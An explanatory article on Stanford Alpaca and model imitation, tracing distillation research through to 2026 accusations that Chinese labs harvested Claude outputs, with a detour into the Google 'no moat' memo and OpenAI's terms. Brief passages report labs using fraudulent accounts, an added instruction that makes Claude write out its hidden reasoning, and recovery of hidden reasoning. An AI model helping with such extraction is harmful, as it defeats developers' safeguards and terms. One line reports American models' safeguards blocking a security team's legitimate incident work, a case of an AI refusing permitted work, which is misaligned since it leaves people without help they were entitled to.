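# Stanford Alpaca and the debate over cheap imitation of OpenAI's models

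## How Alpaca was made, what its test showed, and why the demo closed

Stanford Alpaca is a language model that researchers at Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models released on 13 March 2023. They made it by further training a small Meta model, the seven-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, on 52,000 instructions and answers obtained from text-davinci-003, a commercial OpenAI model. This work cost less than $600. In a small blind test, the team's own judges preferred Alpaca's answers about as often as OpenAI's. The result started an argument, still going on in 2026, about what a cheap imitation of a leading model copies, whether the original's developer can prevent such copying, and what happens to safety if it can't.

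### Base models, instructions and distillation

A language model begins as a base model, a neural network trained only to predict how a text continues. Base models are awkward to use because they may respond to a plain request with more text of the same sort. Willison (2023), in *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development*, gives the example of a user who wants a poem about pandas and has to type an opening that a poem would naturally follow, such as "Here is a poem about pandas:". *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) measured the problem on GPT-3, the base model behind OpenAI's early products. On 119 language tasks, GPT-3 scored 6.8 on a 100-point scale of word overlap with reference answers, mostly because it produced irrelevant or repetitive text and did not stop when it should have. An early OpenAI version of GPT-3 that could follow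 instructions scored 40.8.

The difference between those two scores comes from fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. OpenAI described its procedure in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Paid labelers compared the model's outputs, and the company used their preferences as a reward signal in further training. Models trained through a process like this, including text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT, are called instruction-following models. The human data used to train them was expensive to collect, and OpenAI kept it private.

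An academic lab without that data could get examples from a model that already followed instructions. Training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher) is now called distillation, though the term was originally narrower. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained a small network to match all the probabilities that a large one assigned, including those for wrong answers. An image classifier may give a picture of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but still many times its chance of being a carrot, and that ratio reflects how the network generalises. On a standard set of handwritten digits, their large network made 67 errors and an ordinary small one made 146. The small network made only 74 when they trained it to match the large network's probabilities.

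Strict distillation trains a student language model to minimise −Σ q(k) log p(k) at every position in the text, where q(k) is the teacher model's probability that token k (a word or piece of a word) comes next, p(k) is the student's, and the sum covers the entire vocabulary. If the student's trainers have only the teacher's finished text, the sum shrinks to a single term, −log p(u), where u is the token the teacher happened to produce, and the teacher's probabilities for the other tokens are lost. Lambert's *Lecture 7*, part of a course on training methods, separates this technical sense of "distillation" from the colloquial one, which covers any training of a weaker model on a stronger model's outputs. Stanford's work was distillation only in the colloquial sense. The more exact word is imitation, which means training a student on the outputs of another developer's model without access to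 that model's internals.

Imitating a model requires another capable model to train, and until early 2023 academics had few to choose from. Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February, in four sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) reported in *LLaMA* that the 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks at less than a tenth of its size. Meta AI wrote in *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) that it would license the model only for noncommercial research and decide on each request for access separately. About a week later, on 3 March, a torrent of the model appeared on the message board 4chan, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. CyberScoop, in *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, described it as the most powerful language model then available to the public. Guzman (2023), in *Meta’s large language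 model leak awakens debate*, reported that Meta said it would continue its open research despite the leak. From then on, whatever its licence terms, LLaMA was in practice an open-weight model, meaning that anyone could download, run and alter its trained parameters.

### From 175 seeds to 52,000 answers

The Stanford team borrowed the method of *Self-Instruct* to get instructions with decent answers. Wang and colleagues had started with 175 tasks that they and their labmates wrote by hand, each with one worked example. They showed base GPT-3 eight instructions at a time, six from the handwritten set and two that the model had produced earlier, and let it continue the list. They added a new instruction to the pool only if it scored below 0.7 for word overlap with every instruction already there. GPT-3 then wrote inputs and answers for the new instructions, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3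 on all the resulting data. When one of them checked 200 random records, only 58% of the answers were correct and acceptable. Even so, GPT-3's score on the 119 tasks rose from 6.8 to 39.9, almost level with OpenAI's early instruction-following version.

Self-Instruct used the same model as teacher and student, so no model was imitating another. But Wang and colleagues also report a variant in which text-davinci-003 rewrote all the answers. GPT-3 fine-tuned on the rewritten answers did 10% better in human ratings than GPT-3 fine-tuned on its own answers. This variant comes close to the Stanford design, except that Stanford also used a different student model.

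In *Alpaca*, the announcement of the model, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues describe keeping the 175 seed tasks and using text-davinci-003 instead of base GPT-3 from the start. Their prompt, which Willison reproduces, asked for 20 varied tasks. It listed requirements (not repeating the same verb, not requiring images or sound, keeping answers under 100 words) and then gave three examples drawn from the seeds. Text-davinci-003 continued the list, generating the instruction, input and answer together. Requesting 20 tasks at once greatly reduced the cost, and the team simplified the procedure further by generating only one example per instruction. They ended with 52,000 distinct instructions and their answers, for less than $500 in OpenAI fees.

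Each record has three fields. Here is one, shortened, from the copy of the dataset on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| instruction | "Give three tips for staying healthy." |
| input | (empty) |
| output | "1.Eat a balanced diet … 2. Exercise regularly … 3. Get enough sleep …" |

About 40% of the records also have something in the input field, for instance the article that the instruction asks the model to summarise.

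The last step was ordinary fine-tuning. The team placed each instruction in a fixed template and trained LLaMA 7B to produce the recorded answer, adjusting its parameters to make each token of text-davinci-003's answer more probable. The project's documentation, copied on Ecosyste.ms, specifies three passes through the data in batches of 128 records, which comes to roughly 1,200 parameter updates. The job took three hours on eight A100s, Nvidia's data-centre chip of the time, and cost less than $100 at most cloud providers' prices.

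### What the $600 left out

Fine-tuning Alpaca took three hours on eight chips, or 24 chip-hours. Touvron and colleagues report 82,432 chip-hours on the same kind of chip for the original training of LLaMA 7B, about 3,435 times as much. If 24 chip-hours cost at most $100, Meta's run would have cost up to about $343,000 at the same rate. The gap in training text was even larger, at about 100,000 to one. Meta trained LLaMA 7B on one trillion tokens, while Lambert puts Alpaca's dataset at about 10 million.

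Even $343,000 understates the student model's cost, because it covers only one finished run. Meta's researchers estimated that developing the LLaMA models consumed about 2,638 megawatt-hours of electricity, of which the final runs of all four sizes account for only 777. The figure also excludes what OpenAI spent to train the teacher's base model and pay labelers to work on it. Stanford bought access to the result for under $500. Stanford's own labour is left out too. The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023) counts five doctoral students and three faculty members on a project of just under two months.

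The $600 figure is correct, but it covers only turning a base model built by others into an instruction-following one, using examples from an instruction-following model also built by others. Taori and colleagues claimed no more than that. Others took the claim to be broader, and by 14 March Yudkowsky (2023), a writer on the dangers of AI who thought the result very important, was already explaining that nobody had trained a model from scratch for $600. Tatsunori Hashimoto, the professor who advised the students, told The Stanford Daily that "much of the observed performance of Alpaca comes from LLaMA". He concluded that the base model was still the bottleneck, and he did not expect Alpaca to change the dynamics between the companies.

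### Ninety wins to eighty-nine

The claim that Alpaca matched its teacher model, text-davinci-003, rests on one small test. The five student authors took instructions from a set of 252 that Wang and colleagues had written for *Self-Instruct*, covering areas such as emails, social media posts and productivity tools. They compared the two models' answers without knowing which was which and chose the better one. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89.

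Alpaca won 90 of 179 comparisons, or 50.3%. The usual 95% interval, 1.96 × √(0.25/179) on either side, runs from about 43% to 58%. The data are therefore compatible with a real preference for Alpaca, or with one for text-davinci-003 large enough that a paying customer might care. If judges chose the OpenAI model 55% of the time in the long run, Alpaca would still win 90 or more comparisons in about one in eleven tests of this size. The team would have needed nearly 800 comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap.

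Taori and colleagues do not explain why 73 instructions are missing from the count. If they were ties, the case for similarity is a little stronger, but if the judges skipped them because the answers were hard to assess, it is weaker.

More comparisons would have narrowed the interval but not fixed the test's other limits. The judges had built one of the two models, and although blinding hid the labels, they may have recognized their own model's style. They may also have lacked the expertise to judge some tasks. Wang and colleagues had asked the writers of the instructions to rate the answers because many of the tasks required special expertise, and even those raters agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.57, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement).

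A forced choice between two answers also records only which one a reader prefers, so a fluent answer containing a false statement can win if the reader does not check it. In the team's own example of such an error, Alpaca named the capital of Tanzania as Dar es Salaam, the largest city, which Dodoma replaced as capital in 1974. The team wrote that hallucinations, false statements presented as fact, seemed common in Alpaca "even compared to text-davinci-003", a difference that its own count of preferred answers did not show.

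On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects where guessing earns 25%, Touvron and colleagues report 35.1% for LLaMA 7B, the model Alpaca was built on, and 77.4% for code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model from the same family as Alpaca's teacher. Training on 52,000 short answers, many of them about healthy living and similar topics, seems unlikely to close that gap. Researchers at Berkeley later tested directly whether judges mistake imitation of a model's style for imitation of its ability.

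The reported tie could still be correct, since Alpaca may well have pleased people about as much as text-davinci-003 on short, everyday requests. Its makers said this surprised them, given the model's small size. They called the evaluation preliminary, conceded that it might be limited in scale and diversity, and put a demo online so that others could try the model.

### Eight days online

The demo opened with the announcement on 13 March. The Stanford Daily reports that it closed on 21 March, though the same article inconsistently says this was less than a week after the release. The team said that the demo had mostly served its purpose of presenting the research, and that they were taking it down "given the hosting costs and the inadequacies of our content filters".

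Much of the press gave a different reason. AI Business wrote in the headline of *That Was Fast* that Stanford had removed the demo "for hallucinating". Gizmodo's *Stanford Researchers Take Down Alpaca AI Due to ‘Hallucinations’ and Rising Costs* and TechSpot's *Stanford pulls Alpaca chatbot citing "hallucinations," costs, and safety concerns* used similar wording. All three articles quote the Stanford statement, which does not mention hallucination. Gizmodo concedes that there was no word on what exactly had gone wrong.

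The two explanations concern different faults. The demo's filter was OpenAI's content moderation service, which is meant to catch material that OpenAI's usage policies define as harmful, not factual errors such as a wrong capital city. An inadequate filter lets abusive or dangerous text through, and the team had warned in the documentation that it had not yet fine-tuned Alpaca "to be safe and harmless". The team had also described hallucination, with the Tanzanian example, on the day of release. Hallucination may have played some part in the decision, but nothing the researchers said in public supports the headlines.

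Closing the demo withdrew very little, because the 52,000 records, the code that generated them and the fine-tuning code all stayed on GitHub. The team had judged from the start that the benefit to research outweighed the risk of releasing them. It allowed only academic use, partly because of LLaMA's licence and partly because OpenAI's terms forbid using its outputs to develop competing models. Alpaca's own parameters were harder to release because they were an altered copy of Meta's. The team asked Meta for guidance and later published a weight difference, which is the set of numbers that turns LLaMA 7B into Alpaca. These numbers are useless without LLaMA, but LLaMA was not hard to get after its weights leaked.

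By 16 March, while the demo was still running, engineers at the company Replicate had trained their own Alpaca and published step-by-step instructions (Willison, 2023, *Train and run Stanford Alpaca on your own machine*). Following them took a few hours on one or more rented A100s. Eric J. Wang, a recent Stanford graduate, soon released Alpaca-LoRA, named after a technique that trains a small set of added parameters while leaving the rest of the model unchanged. The Stanford team estimated that the technique cuts the memory needed to fine-tune a model of this size from 112 gigabytes to about 28. The finished model could run on a Raspberry Pi, a $55 computer the size of a credit card. By 2 April, more than 2,400 GitHub users had copied Stanford's code, according to The Stanford Daily.

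## What imitation copies and what it leaves behind

Within weeks of Alpaca's release, anyone with a few hundred dollars could train a similar model, but it was less clear what these student models learned from their teacher. A student model can learn its teacher's style, meaning the length, layout and tone of its answers; skill at a narrow task, such as answering trivia questions; or general ability, meaning the knowledge and reasoning that carry over to tasks missing from its training examples. Alpaca's 90 to 89 result could not show which of these Alpaca had learned.

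### Style without knowledge

In May 2023, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues at Berkeley made the first careful attempt to separate what imitation copies from what it leaves behind. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), they fine-tuned base models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. They got most of this text free from conversations that users had posted online. About 70 crowd workers compared the imitation models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which model had written which, and judged about 70% of the imitation models' answers equal to ChatGPT's or better.

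The team was surprised at how good the answers looked, and then gave the models tests with fixed answers. One was Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge on which ChatGPT scored 31. The researchers compared three versions of each LLaMA model: the base model, one trained on the broad mix of conversations, and one trained on 6,000 short trivia questions and answers that ChatGPT generated in the style of the test.

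| Base model | No imitation | Broad imitation | Narrow imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

Broad imitation lowered both scores, while narrow imitation closed almost two thirds of the 13B model's gap to ChatGPT. Adding more conversations didn't improve scores on MMLU or a coding test either, but using a larger base model did.

Imitation did copy ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, base LLaMA also produced a list 13% of the time, and the student trained on 150 million tokens did so 81% of the time. A second answer from ChatGPT was also a list only 83% of the time, so the student was almost as consistent as ChatGPT. In one example, the researchers asked for a comparison of two machine-learning algorithms. The student produced an overview, a list of differences and a closing summary, as ChatGPT had, but its content was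 completely wrong.

Gudibande and colleagues explain the pattern by arguing that a base model acquires its knowledge in its original training, and that a modest amount of fine-tuning mainly teaches it to use that knowledge. If the model does not know a fact, training it to reproduce ChatGPT's confident statement of that fact may teach it to guess confidently.

The exam scores can reflect wording as well as knowledge. Natural Questions gives credit only for an exact match with a short reference answer, so a model trained on conversations can lose marks for its phrasing. The researchers attribute such declines to a mismatch between conversational training data and the exams. The 6,000 trivia pairs could hardly have contained most of the test's answers, so part of the rise from 20 to 27 probably came from practice at answering briefly. But even if wording explained the whole decline after broad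 imitation, the scores would still show no sign that the student had gained knowledge.

The team also cautioned that ChatGPT might have seen some test questions in training, which would inflate its scores. The researchers had used only simple methods of collecting data and had trained only on finished answers, although a developer could also have ChatGPT grade the imitating model's attempts. Their conclusion was about weak base models. They expected that a group with a base model as good as its rival's could easily mimic the rival's behaviour.

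### Stronger base models and visible reasoning

By 2025 much stronger open-weight models were available, and some teachers had begun to show their work. So-called reasoning models generate a long chain of intermediate steps, a reasoning trace, before they answer. The Chinese lab DeepSeek used its own reasoning model, R1, to produce 800,000 examples and fine-tuned several smaller open-weight models on them. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives the students' scores on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students:

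| Model | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Student, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9% |
| Student, 7 billion | 55.5% |
| Student, 14 billion | 69.7% |
| Student, 32 billion | 72.6% |
| R1, the teacher | 79.8% |

These four models were all built on Qwen models and learned from the same examples, so most of the difference between 28.9% and 72.6% must come from the models DeepSeek started with. Imitation also worked better for a model of this size than training by trial and error with no teacher, which brought a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model to 47.0%.

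A good base model may need very few examples. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), including Alpaca's adviser Tatsunori Hashimoto, fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from Google's Gemini. Training took 26 minutes on 16 chips and raised the model's score on 30 AIME problems from 8 to 15. The score reached 17 when the researchers inserted the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop, so that it kept working. Gemini solved 18. Thirty problems make a small test, but on a set of 500 competition problems the model's errors also fell, from 80 to 37.

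The researchers judged only 53.6% of the 1,000 Gemini solutions to be correct, so the student model can't have gained mainly by memorising right answers. More likely, it learned habits such as checking a step and trying another route, and applied them to mathematics it already knew. That fits Berkeley's explanation of fine-tuning, even though the result looks like the opposite of Berkeley's. The choice of examples also mattered, since training on a random 1,000 from the same pool of 59,000 gave much worse results. Training on the whole pool was not much better than training on the chosen 1,000.

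Between 2023 and 2025, however, the training data had changed along with the base models, from finished answers to full reasoning. Two experiments from 2026 show how much the reasoning adds. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter Llama model on the output of commercial GPT, Claude and Gemini models:

| Training data | GSM8K (school word problems) | MATH (harder problems) |
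|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76% | 1.01% |
| Questions and answers only | 3.43% | 11.25% |
| Gemini traces | 51.75% | 12.09% |
| Claude traces | 53.57% | 16.33% |
| GPT traces | 54.78% | 14.83% |

This directly measures what a student model gains from current American models, and the gain on school problems is very large. Some of it probably comes from practice with the expected format, since the untrained model scored only 0.76% and so probably often failed to give a usable answer. On the harder problems, the traces added between one and five points over plain answers, which suggests that a small model gains little from reasoning about mathematics that is too hard for it.

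The second experiment, in *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), tested agents that operate websites. A student model completed 41.5% of tasks when its training data included the teacher's reasoning and 33.6% when the researchers removed it. Truncating the reasoning produced worse results than removing it, perhaps because the student learned to stop before finishing its own reasoning.

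The most capable teacher model is not always the best one, because a reasoning trace helps a student model only if the student can follow it. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) paired many teachers with many students and found that teachers with 235 billion and 671 billion parameters were often less effective than one with 32 billion.

### From 52,000 examples to 151 million exchanges

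These experiments used open data and small student models. The 2026 dispute is about whether Chinese companies have secretly used the same method on a far larger scale to keep up with American ones. In February, Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, accused three Chinese labs of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). In September it published larger counts in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). All the figures below are minimums.

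| Company | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million | May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 |
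| MiniMax | 13 million | – | – |

Alpaca's makers used 52,000 examples. The February total is about 300 times that, and Alibaba's count alone is about 2,900 times. But an exchange with Claude is not necessarily a training example. Anthropic reports that Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning traces it had already collected. Anthropic also reports that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as if their own models had produced them. They saved an unknown number of these exchanges for training.

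The labs' methods suggest that they wanted Claude's written reasoning, the kind of material that had proved valuable in the experiments. Claude normally hides its full reasoning from users. Alibaba added a fixed instruction to its requests that made Claude write out its reasoning before answering, then used the transcripts to fine-tune its Qwen models. Moonshot and DeepSeek found a way to recover the hidden reasoning from earlier sessions. Anthropic also says that in its own research, fewer exchanges than these labs collected were enough to significantly improve coding, reasoning and the use of software tools, but it gives no figures for the improvement.

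In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, who helped build the open-weight model Olmo 3, estimated how many tokens the February numbers represent. He assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives a total of 150 to 400 billion, or 15,000 to 40,000 times Alpaca's 10 million. Lambert himself compared the total with the 20 billion tokens of fine-tuning data for Olmo 3, and he thought the data the Chinese labs collected could meaningfully improve a model. But he expected DeepSeek's share, 150,000 exchanges, to have a negligible effect. That judgement does not extend to the 12.1 million exchanges Anthropic counted in two weeks of July.

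At the same length, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would come to between 1.5 and 3.8 trillion tokens. DeepSeek trained the base model behind R1 on 14.8 trillion. The Berkeley team argued in 2023 that imitation data amounted to perhaps a thousandth of the text used to train a base model, and that broad imitation would need much closer to the full amount. If Alibaba kept and used most of what it collected, that argument is now much weaker.

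### The claim that distillation is the core

The US government made the strongest version of the accusation in September 2026. In a joint advisory, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA wrote that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' development strategy. They inferred this from the size and sophistication of the campaigns. The advisory does not estimate how much worse any Chinese model would be without the copied data.

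The agencies' account also has a problem with dates. They write that DeepSeek distilled a dozen American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, which it released in December 2024 and January 2025. But their list of teachers includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. Both came out after the period the agencies specify, and DeepSeek could not have used either to train the original V3 or R1. The agencies may have meant the updated versions of V3 and R1 that DeepSeek released during 2025, but they describe R1 as a model "released in early 2025". Older models on the list, such as GPT-4o, could have served as teachers.

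The agencies also assert that Moonshot extracted "significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train Kimi K3. Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July 2026, according to the blogger scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic had suspended access to Fable 5 for everyone in June, after the US government placed it under export controls. Before the advisory came out, Lambert concluded in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that, given the timeline, Fable 5 "likely had no impact" on K3, though it could help later models.

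Anthropic's September report tends to support Lambert, since Anthropic had every reason to mention such a theft. The report describes Moonshot drawing on Claude Opus, an older line of models, and describes only one attempt on Fable, by Zhipu, which gave up because of the model's safeguards. The agencies may have intelligence that Anthropic lacks, but they published none on this point.

People also cite the fact that Kimi K3 sometimes identifies itself as Claude, but this is weak evidence of copied ability. *Model self identification could be subliminally transferred* describes fine-tuning open models on a teacher's answers to 1,000 everyday questions, after discarding every answer that named a model or a lab. The fine-tuned models often began to call themselves GPT or Claude anyway. Models seem to pick up a teacher's name along with its style, which the student models in the Berkeley study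 also learned easily. Kimi K3's use of Claude's name probably does show that text from Claude reached Moonshot's training data, but it doesn't show what else the model gained from that text.

### Why reinforcement learning limits what copied text can do

Lambert doubts that distillation is decisive, mainly because labs now put so much of their effort into reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. Alpaca's makers did not use it. In DeepSeek's version, the model makes 16 attempts at a question and a program scores each one. Training then makes each attempt more or less probable in proportion to (r − m)/s, where r is that attempt's reward and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of all 16 rewards. If one attempt is right (reward 1) and fifteen are wrong (reward 0), the right one gets a weight of about +3.9 and each wrong one about −0.26. If all sixteen fail,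 every reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from the question.

Copied reasoning can help a model achieve its first successes in a field where it would otherwise always fail. Lambert gives research-level physics, where American labs are far ahead, as a likely example. After that, the model has to generate its own attempts, because reinforcement learning works by correcting what the model itself tends to do. Generating these attempts takes most of the computation in reinforcement learning, and another company's transcripts can't replace them. Lambert therefore thinks that distillation mattered more before labs scaled up reinforcement learning, and that its importance is falling.

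DeepSeek's results give this argument some support. The company trained R1-Zero from its base model by reinforcement learning alone, which raised the AIME score from 15.6% to 77.9%, close to R1's 79.8%. However, *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that the web pages used to train the base model contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says it did not add such text intentionally. To check that reinforcement learning works without it, the team repeated the method on a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model released before OpenAI's first reasoning model. That model reached 22.3%, well above the 7.9% of the ordinary instruction-following version but far below R1's level.

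A teacher model can also contribute to reinforcement learning without supplying the attempts the student model learns from. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, and Alibaba used it to help build the environments in which its models train. The Berkeley team left a similar approach untested in 2023. Lambert thinks there was too little grading to have had a substantial effect, but he was judging from the numbers Anthropic had published by then, and an environment remains useful for as long as a lab keeps training in it.

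The companies' use of computing power also counts against the idea that copying has replaced research. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* estimates that MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more of it on experiments than on their final training runs. They would have little reason to run so many experiments if they could learn what to do from American models' transcripts. Lambert sees their use of Claude partly as a way of renting computing power that they cannot buy. Export controls have left China's developers with a large and growing shortage of it, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) by the Washington think tank CNAS.

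In April 2026, the White House took a position similar to the Berkeley paper's. It wrote in a memorandum, quoted in Lebovic's *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (2026), that models made by unauthorised distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original" and only appear comparable on select benchmarks. Lebovic thinks this was true until a few months earlier, and offers the cybersecurity skills of Zhipu's GLM 5.1 as a counterexample. Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, and beat Fable 5 on 12. Moonshot chose these benchmarks, so K3's true margin over Opus is likely smaller. But if K3 is better than Opus at even some of these tasks, Moonshot must have added something that it did not copy from Opus.

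By Epoch AI's measure, Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. Labs would show a lag like that whether they depended on copying or did their own research with fewer chips. Distinguishing between these explanations would require training the same large model twice, with and without transcripts from American models, and only the accused labs have the data to do it.

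## Whether technology or contract protects a leading lab

A moat, to investors, is a lasting advantage that keeps competitors from taking a company's customers. In spring 2023, a Google researcher argued in an internal memo that neither Google nor OpenAI had one. Someone leaked the memo on a public Discord server, and Patel and Ahmad (2023) published it in the newsletter SemiAnalysis on 4 May, seven weeks after Alpaca's release, under the title *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*. They presented it as one employee's opinion and wrote that neither they nor the other researchers they had asked agreed with it.

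### The Google memo

The memo's author believed that free models built on LLaMA were nearly as good as Google's, and that almost anyone could improve them for about $100. The author expected many people making quick changes to small models to soon overtake a company that slowly retrained a huge one, and asked "who would pay for a Google product with usage restrictions" if a good free one had none. The author also thought secrecy would not help, because Google's researchers regularly left for other companies and took their knowledge with them. The memo advised Google to publish some small models itself and to learn from outside developers.

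The $100 figure depended on low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, the technique behind Alpaca-LoRA. A language model consists largely of matrices, which are big tables of numbers, and ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every number in them. LoRA leaves an original matrix W alone and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model computes with W + BA. Training adjusts only B and A. A typical matrix in LLaMA 7B has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, they hold 65,536 numbers in total, which is 256 times fewer. The reduction is greater with a larger W or thinner B and A, and the memo puts it at up to several thousand times. Developers can also add one update on top of another, so their improvements accumulate, whereas training a new model from scratch discards them.

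The memo presents Alpaca as the start of this cheap fine-tuning, although the author thought Alpaca-LoRA mattered more than Stanford's own model because it was trained within hours on a single gaming graphics card. The memo's evidence that the results were good included Vicuna, a 13-billion-parameter model that researchers from several universities trained for about $300 on ChatGPT conversations users had posted on the sharing site ShareGPT. Using GPT-4 as the judge, the researchers reported that Vicuna matched Bard, Google's chatbot at the time.

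The author called Vicuna's evaluation method "suspect" but still counted the model as progress. The author also cited Koala, a similar model from Berkeley, because users preferred it to ChatGPT or had no preference more than half the time. That would be true even if 45% of users preferred ChatGPT, 25% preferred Koala and 30% had no preference. Like Alpaca's test, the Vicuna and Koala evaluations measured only what judges liked, and the Berkeley study of imitation soon showed that judges' preferences were a poor guide to a model's knowledge.

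The memo's other weak point was its dependence on Meta. Its $100 figure, like Alpaca's $600, left out the cost of the base model. The author recognized this dependence and named Meta the one clear winner, since outsiders were improving its model for free. But if companies stopped giving away good base models, outsiders would soon have no new ones to improve for $100.

### Prices and customers in 2026

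Companies kept releasing free models, but the models grew much larger. By July 2026, the strongest included Moonshot's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, and Alibaba was planning to release the weights of Qwen3.8 Max, with 2.4 trillion. Each is more than four times the size of the 540-billion-parameter model used in the memo as an example of Google's slow and expensive approach. In hindsight, the memo's weakest claim is that quick work on small models would beat size.

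The claim that free models would come close to the best has held up better. In *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026), the Republican congressman Pat Harrigan puts the American industry's lead over other countries at six to 12 months. Epoch AI's average of seven months falls within that range. The gap is small, but free models have not closed it, and many customers pay for the newest capabilities.

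Ben Thompson, a business analyst, discusses those customers in *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* (Stratechery, July 2026) and points out that models with free weights still cost money to run. Kimi K3 costs $15 per million tokens of output and OpenAI's Sol costs $30, so K3 loses its price advantage on output if it needs twice as many tokens to do the same job. Thompson cites reports that it needs significantly more tokens than Sol. He also writes that Anthropic and OpenAI don't have enough computing power to meet customer demand. Anthropic rents extra capacity from SpaceXAI at a high price and still resells it at a profit. People are therefore paying a great deal for restricted models three years after the memo's author doubted that they would.

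Some customers have switched to open models. Simple Model's *Artificial Intelligence* cites a report by The Information that open models' share of tokens on one service where developers compare models rose from 34% in January 2026 to about 65% in June. Developers who use such a service are probably more sensitive to price than most, and open models' share of revenue is lower than their share of tokens because they charge less. If every open model cost half as much as a closed one, 65% of the tokens would bring in about 48% of the revenue, and many open models are far cheaper than that. Restrictions also drive customers away, as the memo's author predicted. When Hugging Face was investigating a break-in to its systems, the safeguards on American models blocked its security team's requests, so the team used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from China's Zhipu.

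Thompson expects prices to fall once there is enough computing power, but he does not expect this to ruin the leading labs. In a market where every supplier's product is equally good, the price settles at the running cost of the most expensive supplier that buyers still need. He imagines three suppliers with costs of $10, $15 and $20 per unit. If buyers need all three, the price is $20, so the cheapest supplier earns $10 on every unit and the most expensive earns nothing. Thompson thinks the leading labs will be the cheap suppliers, because they have months to make a model cheaper to run before anyone else matches its ability. He gives no running costs for either side to support this forecast. He also thinks the labs benefit from their many users' data and from coding tools that customers rarely abandon. Imitation could shorten the labs' head start, but it would not give a competitor their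 users or their computing power.

### What it means to compete

OpenAI has also tried to protect itself by contract. In terms of use dated 14 March 2023, OpenAI (2023) forbade customers to "use output from the Services to develop models that compete with OpenAI". The ban was already in place when Alpaca was released a day earlier, and the Stanford team cited it in its announcement. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), in force for consumers since 1 January, repeat the ban in almost the same words and also forbid extracting output automatically. Under these terms, users own the output even though they may not use it to develop competing models.

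None of these documents defines "compete", not even the contract that OpenAI offered businesses from May 2025, which has several pages of definitions, including one for "Reverse Engineer". That contract does let customers use outputs to train models that mainly classify or organise data, provided they don't share those models. OpenAI presumably added this exception because it thought the clause might otherwise cover even a spam filter.

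Whether Alpaca broke OpenAI's terms depends on what "compete" means, which the terms do not define. The Stanford team accepted those terms when it bought its data directly from OpenAI. It released the model for academic use only, and Alpaca took few if any paying customers from OpenAI. But the team had built Alpaca to do the same work as text-davinci-003, and the clause applies to competing models rather than competing companies. If the Google memo is right that people will not pay when something free is as good, then a free model is a competitor.

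It is unclear whom the clause binds in Vicuna's case, because the training text came from conversations that people had posted on ShareGPT. Those people had not developed a model, and OpenAI's 2023 terms let them publish what they received. According to the memo, Vicuna's makers got around OpenAI's restrictions by taking the text from ShareGPT. They may not have, because the clause covers "output from the Services", no matter who asked for it, and so could still bind anyone who had accepted the terms for some other reason. Vicuna's makers used GPT-4 as their judge, so at least one of them presumably had an OpenAI account. A developer with no account would have had a much better defence.

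Databricks, a software company, avoided both questions with Dolly 2.0, also released in 2023. Its employees wrote the instructions and answers so that the training data would contain nothing from OpenAI. The clause thus changed a company's behaviour without a court enforcing it. Individuals had less reason to worry, and the memo's author thought legal action against them impractical.

### Would a court enforce the clause?

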